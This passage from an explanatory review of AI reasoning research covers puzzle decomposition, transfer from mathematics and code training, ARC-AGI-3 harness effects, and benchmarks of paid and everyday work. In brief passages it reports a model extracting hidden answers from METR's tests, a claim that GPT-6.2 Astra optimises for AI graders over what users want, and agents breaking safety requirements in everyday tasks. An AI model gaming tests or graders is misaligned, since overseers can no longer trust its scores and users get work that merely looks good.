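The model did only part of the work. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and ordinary software kept track of the discs, threw out suspicious replies and counted the votes. The model contributed over a million correct answers to very small questions, which shows that its errors on this puzzle were rare and mostly independent. It never had to keep track of a long plan or detect that one was failing. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks can be split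 up this way. They report promising early results with a version that splits up multiplication problems by itself.

### When voting picks the wrong answer

This method works less well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the puzzle and asked for one move per call, as MAKER does. For most moves, the models were almost always right, but on a few positions they were wrong more than half the time. On those positions, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes the right answer less likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead gives it less than 2% of the time.

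With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort succeeded in 20% of its runs with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15 and 96% with 16. The length of the solution can't explain this pattern, since 16 checkers take more moves than 15. Different models also struggled with different positions, so those positions aren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé give the model more context when its answers disagree. The model plays out eight moves from the current position and from the one before, and the system takes a vote on those moves. A wrong move often leads to trouble within a few moves, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with 13 to 16 checkers, and OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 76% of the time with 13, where voting on single moves had failed. This suggests that isolating each step, though it protects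 a model from its earlier mistakes, also removes context it needs to notice new ones.

### Newer models

Later models collapse too, but on larger problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most kinds up to level five or six, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview close behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, typically broke down between levels one and three on puzzles with many constraints or several stages of planning. Models got furthest on Tower of Hanoi, where the same rule applies throughout, and broke down earlier on Checker Jumping, Rubik's cube and graph colouring.

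The most recent models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested both at high reasoning effort on problems based on circuits of depth 15, 127 and 255. Without tools, Sol solved ten out of ten problems at depth 15 and Opus solved six. Both models' accuracy collapsed at the greater depths, and failed requests weren't the cause, since every run there finished. With a tool for running code, both solved all ten problems at depth 15 and did much better at the greater depths than they had without it.

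An agent working on software normally has such a tool, so a collapse without tools is weak evidence of how far it will get on steps it can hand to a program. Errors can still compound across the steps that depend on the model's own judgement, unless the agent notices and fixes its mistakes.

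## Does training on mathematics and code help in other fields?

Developers do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. If this training also makes a model better at law or medicine, developers get those gains without needing a way to check legal or medical answers.

### Two ways to test for transfer

Researchers can test for transfer by comparing released models with the models their developers started from. If a model trained on mathematics beats its starting model on legal questions, the training may have transferred. Researchers can cover many models this way, including some they couldn't afford to train. But released models differ in their data, algorithm and length of training all at once, and many were trained on several fields, so researchers can't tell from the comparison which of these caused a change.

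The other way is a controlled test, in which researchers train copies of one model, each on a single field, and test every copy on all the fields. This can show what the training field itself contributes. Such experiments are expensive, so researchers mostly run them briefly on small models. The results may also depend on the starting model, which was already trained on a great deal of text about some fields and little about others.

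### Eighteen released models and three new ones

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their starting models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which includes law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables. On average, the models scored 2.9 points higher than their starting models in the fields they had been trained on and 3.2 points lower in the others.

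Training on mathematics helped with code, and vice versa. Models trained on code alone improved by 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. The training helped little in other fields. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they had trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 in other fields, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in both.

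Some of the changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Fino1-8B scored 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, down from 3.3% before it was trained on finance. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing would get about a third right. The 3.3% score suggests that the scoring program could rarely find a usable answer even before the training, so the drop is almost no evidence about medical reasoning.

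For the controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one field.

- The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and also improved in code, but it got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Over everything outside mathematics, it lost 1.8 points.
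- The code copy improved in code and got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive questions.
- The knowledge copy improved in mathematics but got worse on the tests in its own field.

To explain the odd last result, Hu and colleagues suggest that fields like law and finance share no common pattern of reasoning, so training in one does little to improve performance in another. If so, "knowledge-intensive reasoning" is a label for several unrelated skills.

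A different training algorithm gave similar results, and the gap between mathematics and the other fields widened as training went on. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, mathematics training raised scores in the other fields by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain. So training in one field sometimes helped in others, but only slightly.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

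The training method seems to matter as much as the field. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models that were good at mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at everyday tasks such as following instructions.

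To check that the training method was responsible, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another was trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for correct answers.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Everyday language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
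| None (base model) | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

"Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, code and planning. The paper reports an average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning in this category, but the four scores average 51.0%. Much of the apparent transfer comes from the planning benchmark, where the base model scored 10.7% and both trained copies scored above 65%. Excluding planning, reinforcement learning gained 9.5 points in this category and supervised fine-tuning gained about one.

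Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transferability index = 100 × (mean relative gain on other tasks ÷ mean relative gain in mathematics)

A positive value means that the other tasks improved too, but the size of the index can mislead. A copy that imitated short solutions without thinking scored 741.5 on other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning, largely because it had improved little in mathematics.

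Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. A model trained to imitate another model's text has to raise the probability of many tokens it would rarely have produced itself. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts, which were already fairly probable, so smaller changes are enough.

They measured the movement with KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when they are identical. On an instruction-following test, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions. They also asked the models to write a resignation e-mail. The reply from the reinforcement-learning copy contained 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The reply from a copy trained by imitation contained 158, including many uses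 of "Wait" and "Hmm".

The evidence that this movement causes the losses is weaker. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal activity had shifted. On everyday tasks, the shift was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) as for imitation of long solutions (38.2), although the models scored 53.2% and 21.1% respectively. The copy trained by imitation also got only 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information. Guessing yes or no should get about half right, so the copy may have been failing to answer in the expected form, which would be a less serious fault than forgetting how to do the task.

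The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from text it generated itself. Supervised training also transfers well if it is on-policy, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

The choice of reward matters too. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Training it to imitate worked examples reduced the share of true theorems it recognised as true from 27% to zero, presumably because every statement in that training was false. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for disproving the statement raised this share to 65%. When the reward also gave partial credit, the share was only 34%, although both versions found the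 same number of counterexamples.

### Which field helped which

Four studies trained models on one field at a time with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and then tested them on several.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems from six fields. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each field. In GURU, "simulation" means predicting what code will do without running it. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using programs that generate unlimited new problems.

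*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with the "instruct" version, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four fields.

The table gives changes in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues show their results as a colour chart without numbers.

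| Study and starting model | Trained on | Helped | Helped little or hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Mathematics, code or science | The other two of these fields | Logic, simulation, tables |
| Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Algorithms | Algebra +29.1, geometry +22.3, arithmetic +15.6 | No loss reported |
| The same | Algebra | Arithmetic +16.6, algorithms +7.2 | ARC (grid puzzles) −2.3 |
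| The same | Games | Algebra +21.8 | ARC −2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Mathematics | Puzzles +15.0 | Code −6.9 |
| The same | Code | Zebra logic puzzles +31.0 | MATH-500 −5.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | MATH-500 +3.0 | Countdown (number puzzles) −1.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Logic +9.0, science +9.0 | Puzzles +3.8 |
| The same | Logic | MATH-500 +24.2, science +13.4 | Puzzles +3.4 |

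Training in almost any field improves a model's mathematics, except that training the base model on code does not. To improve at logic or puzzles, a model usually has to train on that kind of problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on logic raised the logic score by 76.6 points, while training on any other field raised it by at most 12.8.

Training on a new field can also undo earlier training, depending on the order. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% in science after training on science alone, but fell to 25.4% when they then trained it on mathematics. With mathematics first and science second, it reached 40.8%. Mixing the fields is often safer. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six fields together did about as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, or better, though the mixed model was trained on six times as many problems in total.

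### From checkable answers to conversation

None of those studies included training on open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a letter, which have no single correct answer. Developers usually train models for these requests with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences to score whole replies. When researchers compare this method with RLVR, they normally change both the prompts and the reward.

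In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training prompts from that of the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, taken from competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or chat. For the mathematics and web questions, they tried both an answer checker and a reward model. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, measures how often a judge model rates a reply above one from a reference model, corrected for length.

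| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Answer checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

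The gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on the prompts or the reward used in training. The copy of the model trained on chat matched the copy trained on mathematics on MATH-500, although it was trained without reference answers. The mathematics copy scored slightly higher on the AIME exams (14.3% compared with 11.7%).

Training on mathematics also helped with chat, but the gain was limited. A model from another project trained with an answer checker on 46 times as many prompts as the mathematics copy, but scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 (30.3%). With chat prompts and a reward model, scores kept rising as the number of prompts grew from 1,000 to 5,000. This fits the finding in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that training a model's thinking generalises poorly to ordinary chat when the training covers only fields with checkable answers.

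The chat scores depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the mathematics copy's score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the chat copy's from 61.2% to 21.9%, but the chat copy stayed well ahead. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model. All these models answered within about 3,000 tokens and without a thinking mode, so the results may not apply to models with very long chains of thought.

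### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured the starting model. Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and reported its MATH-500 score as 71.6%. Yang and colleagues started from the same model, but in their runs it scored around 40% after the first training step. Mathematics training then added 8.2 points in the first study and 25.7 in the second. A low starting score leaves more room for gains that come only from learning how to present an answer.

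The science results in Yang and colleagues' study have the same problem. Their model started at about 10% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would get 25%. After mathematics training, it scored 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing. The gain is therefore poor evidence that training on mathematics improves scientific reasoning.

Answer format may also explain much of the benefit for puzzles. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 0.3% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Training on mathematics raised this to 21.5%, and training on code raised it to 31.2%. But the instruct version scored 31.5% before any of this training, so the base model may mostly have learned to lay out its answer as the test required. On Cheng and colleagues' own Zebra puzzles, another mathematics-trained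 version of Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1%.

The format of a model's answers can hide transfer as well as create it. Li and colleagues found that code training raised the instruct model's mathematics score but lowered the base model's. They read the base model's outputs and found it had picked up the rigid layout of the code problems, so the scoring program often couldn't extract its answers to other questions.

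The choice of tests can also change the conclusion. In Li and colleagues' study, the mathematics training that "hurt code" raised the base model's score on HumanEval by 12 points but lowered its score on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, by 26. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training in other fields raised scores more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Training on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mix of difficulties raised the AIME score by 5.9 points but lowered the HumanEval score by 9.2.

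Cheng and colleagues favour another explanation, based on how much text about each field the base model was originally trained on. Mathematics, code and science are common in that text, so the model already has skills there that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out. Logic puzzles and simulations are rarer, so the model has to learn them from problems of the same kind. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where many of the researchers work, explains that on this view reasoning is a collection of field-specific skills.

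This is a plausible hypothesis, but researchers inferred what was in the models' training data instead of measuring it. It fits the earlier finding that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by about 20 points. It also fits Yang and colleagues' result that logic training raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did (24.2 points compared with 25.7). A Qwen model's gain in mathematics after training in another field is therefore poor evidence of a shared reasoning skill.

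If much of the broad gain is a one-time improvement in how an untuned model answers questions, the gain should be smaller when the starting model has already been tuned. Hu and colleagues started from a model that could already reason, and found no overall gain outside the training field. In Reasoning Gym, Stojanovski and colleagues started from an instruct model and still reported large gains. But that model scored only 0.8% on the geometry problems before training, and they acknowledge that some of the early rise in reward came from learning the required format. Their mathematics training also added 9.7 points on MATH for Qwen but only 1.1 for Llama, which suggests that the starting model made a large difference.

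### Harder, combined and new kinds of problem

Transfer has limits even within mathematics. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) describes a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that generates problems from 40 templates. The researchers used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on sets of 1,000 problems, then changed the test problems in three ways.

- **Harder versions.** The models gained 38 points on average on familiar kinds of problem and 19 on moderately harder versions. Training on difficulty levels one to four brought only a minimal gain at level five.
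- **Combined skills.** The models learned to find greatest common divisors and to solve polynomial equations. When a problem required them to find a divisor and then use it in an equation, performance dropped sharply.
- **New methods.** Some problems looked familiar but needed a different approach, such as a clever counting argument instead of listing every case. The models typically stayed near zero even after training.

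Difficulty combining skills matters most for claims about general reasoning, because real problems rarely need only one technique. The small letter-shifting models also failed on new combinations of familiar operations, although the models here were much larger and were trained with reinforcement learning. However, 1,000 training problems is very few. GRPO also can't learn from problems that a model never solves, so the near-zero scores may partly reflect how hard the problems were for a model of this size.

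### Lambert's case for generalisation

In *Why reasoning models will generalize*, an Interconnects newsletter essay from when DeepSeek-R1 first became popular, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the gains from training on mathematics and code will spread to other fields. He mainly argues that the benefits of a chain of thought, such as keeping intermediate results, come from the way language models work and aren't specific to mathematics. He also suggests that training teaches a model to use more computation on harder problems, which would be useful in any field.

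Lambert expected that within about three years, reasoning models would be superhuman in checkable fields and clearly better than ordinary models in many others, including some where no program can check the answer. On the remaining tasks, he thought they would still be better but cost more to run.

His evidence came from large models. DeepSeek-R1 had done well on a creative-writing and humour leaderboard, and OpenAI had reported that a reasoning model trained on safety policies also handled unfamiliar safety cases well. Neither example shows transfer from mathematics, because DeepSeek had included general requests in R1's training and OpenAI had trained its model directly on safety. OpenAI had used another model to judge whether it followed the policies.

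Lambert also expected better reasoning models to make better judges, which developers could use to train models in fields without a program to check the answers. This approach doesn't need transfer between fields. Yin and colleagues' results support it, since training with a reward model and chat prompts improved chat far more than training on mathematics did. The experiments count more against the idea that training on mathematics and code alone would be enough.

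Even there, they can't rule out broader transfer in much larger models. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs used about 61,000 answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million during training. A large model trained for that long might learn habits, such as checking its work, that a small model doesn't pick up in a few hours.

The little evidence on scale doesn't support this, however. Cheng and colleagues saw very similar patterns of transfer in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family improved more in the training field than outside it, and that longer training on mathematics widened the gap.

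## How well do current models handle unfamiliar tasks and tasks that call for judgement?

The flagship models of late 2026 do well in many fields, but their developers may have trained them on all of those fields, so this breadth doesn't prove transfer. Tasks unlike anything a developer could have prepared for are a better test.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 in an attempt to supply such tasks. It consists of abstract, turn-based games with several levels each. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal.

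ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* bases its comparison with people on games played by about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the baseline is 40 actions and a model finishes the level in 120, the model was less efficient. The baseline excludes people who gave up on the level, so it is harder to beat than the performance of a typical person who tried.

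The efficiency comparison counts only actions in the game, so a model can write thousands of tokens between two moves without lowering its efficiency. The comparison therefore measures how much experience of a game the player needs, but not how much computation the player uses to learn from that experience.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the interface that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different developers. ARC Prize hasn't published the games used for these scores, so Astra can't simply have memorised them from the web. But it has put other games online, and a developer could write hundreds of similar ones and train a model on them. We can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from such training.

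### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

ARC Prize also tested Astra on the same games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which differed in what the model could keep from earlier moves. Astra's best score rose to 99.9%.

On the Standard harness, the model receives all the information it needs to solve a game, but it has to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary.

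| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. With reasoning set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting probably comes from keeping a usable record of the game so far.

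In the first column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more in its notes, which are all it keeps on this harness.

Better memory also made the runs cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, compared with about $26,100 for the 62.7% run. Where Astra solved a game at the same effort level with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

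OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction tripled Sol's scores. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. Many news reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol and one that the harness can't explain.

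The 62.7% figure is the right one for ranking models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. The 99.9% figure is closer to what a customer gets from OpenAI's own software. It is arguably also closer to the human test in one respect, since people remember the last few moves without writing them down. The adapter supplies memory, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies hints about the games.

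The claim that Astra matches people also depends on the harness. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That result comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, where Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median successful player.

### How Astra plays

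In ARC Prize's games, leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they learned to finish the games, because it thought they would need much more trial and error. This is true of brute-force methods.

Astra's notes help to explain this. For each game, Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take in which order. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other models also took notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

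In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a further program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

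These results are better evidence of handling the unfamiliar than a high score in law or medicine. Astra had to discover the games' rules for itself, which goes beyond the disguised planning puzzles, where the prompt stated the rules and changed only the names. But in these games the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

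### One general ability or many?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Greg Burnham, used principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying quantities that best account for a large table of scores. The main one was general capability. A second separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models stood out at the agent end, so Burnham called this second quantity "Claudiness".

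The idea can be written as a simple formula:

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ average for b + (weight of b × general level of m) + remainder

The weight measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the general level. If all quantities are standardized, and two benchmarks have weights of 0.8 and 0.9 and unrelated remainders, their scores have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Someone who knows a model's score on one could make a decent guess at its score on the other.

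A common factor of this kind is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the skills are connected inside the model. If every developer adds more mathematics, law and programming to its training each year, scores in all three will rise together, even if practice in one field does nothing for the others. Training larger models on more text would produce the same pattern. The single-field training experiments are a more direct test, and they found much narrower gains.

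Models' time horizons can differ greatly between fields. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reported that the leading models of the time had 50% time horizons of roughly one to several hours on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required them to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a model that could do a two-hour programming task might manage only a one- to three-minute task of this kind. The horizons in both areas were growing at similar rates.

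Computer use has improved a great deal since those figures were published, as GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 shows. The comparison is still a good reason not to quote one time horizon as if it applied to all work.

Recent progress has been uneven too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress didn't speed up in the same way on a fourth benchmark, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may have neglected work without tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

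How easily an answer can be checked may not fully explain why agents are so much stronger at some kinds of task than at others. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon* used METR's records of agents at work to test several possible explanations and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of a task can describe the pattern.

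### Designing tests and judging arguments

Much skilled work lacks the kind of definite goal that even ARC-AGI-3 provides. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

METR included tasks of this kind in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the abilities a model would need to speed up AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

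Designing a test takes judgement because a test can run without errors and still be worthless. The designer has to foresee whether the tasks measure the intended ability, whether a model could cheat, and whether anyone would learn something new from the result. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers from some of METR's tests, which shows how easily good designers overlook a loophole.

Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff, for instance if it is competent but not worth building. In that case, the designs improved noticeably within a year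 but still weren't good enough to use. Neither statement alone is enough to show whether models can do the work.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Arguments have no answer key, so testers can only compare a model's scores with those of people whose judgement they trust, and some of the shortfall could reflect different taste. The result still matters for training, because Lambert hopes to use reasoning models as judges. If a judge model is worse than people at rating arguments, a model trained to get high scores from it will learn its mistakes.

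Something like this may already be happening. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. He bases this on his own impression and on user feedback, which he describes as mostly negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

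Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends in how well models perform on tasks that are hard to verify. A program can grade thousands of attempts at a coding problem overnight, but an expert has to grade each evaluation design, and experts may apply a different standard a year later.

### Paid work

Two benchmarks from 2025 tried to measure paid work directly, and their first results could hardly have been more different.

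OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet. Other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025, when graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

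The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, game development and audio. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at launch, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

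Much of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the choice of projects and the rule for success, so neither score measures the share of work that AI can do. GDPval provides the files the model needs and requires a document or similar output, which suits a language model. A Remote Labor Index project may involve producing a playable game or a set of architectural drawings, and one corrupted file or missing part can make the whole delivery unacceptable.

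The agents in those first results are about a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to how well current agents could do the same projects. OpenAI still uses an internal second version of GDPval and included results from it in the charts it published for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a developer's score on a test that only it can run is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

### Everyday tasks

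In November 2026, OpenAI published results from a benchmark of everyday tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall and GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı*. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% on coordinating volunteers before a flood and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes.

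To build its everyday task benchmark, OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 users about what they would like an assistant to do, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. About 100 people then wrote tasks, the personal details the model would need, and the marking criteria. They had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. Someone proposing a financial-planning task, for instance, should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

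Marking against written criteria is sensible for work that has no single correct answer. But Head Topics notes that AI companies use standard evaluations to train and improve their models. Once a developer trains a model on everyday tasks with written criteria, a high score on similar tasks no longer shows that it coped with something unfamiliar.

ShellBench, also published in November 2026, gives a less favourable picture. Its makers, who include researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Red Hat, Hugging Face, Parsewave and the OpenClaw Foundation, drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. The agent has to complete multi-step personal tasks in an environment containing e-mails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or phishing attempts.

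The most advanced agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra did best, but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

That measure requires every run to succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If an agent had the same chance on every task and its runs were independent, it would need to succeed on about 79% of runs to pass all three half the time, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. A user who delegates a task usually wants it done the first time and can't pick the best of three, so consistency matters more to them than to a mathematician who can check several attempted proofs.

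Many failures involved something that the agent should have noticed for itself:

- In 79.5% of cases, agents failed to take into account that someone had to pick up a child from school.
- In 40.3% of attempts at a task about bills, they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments.
- In 18.6% of attempts at a task about handing over a laptop, they failed to recognise and hide a confidential access token for a bank upload.

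Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts. About 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result broke one, so a benchmark that checked only the result would have counted them as successes. These tasks are hard because the relevant fact may be in a calendar entry that the request never mentions, though none of them sounds intellectually demanding compared with a competition problem.

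OpenAI's 80% and ShellBench's "fewer than half" can both be correct, because OpenAI's figure is an average score against criteria that users wrote, while ShellBench's requires complete success three times in a row.

The harness also affected these results, though the choice of model generally mattered more. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The harness made more difference for stronger models. The researchers didn't test the models in the companies' consumer assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Duet, where the results could be better or worse.

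## How is the length of task a model can finish measured?

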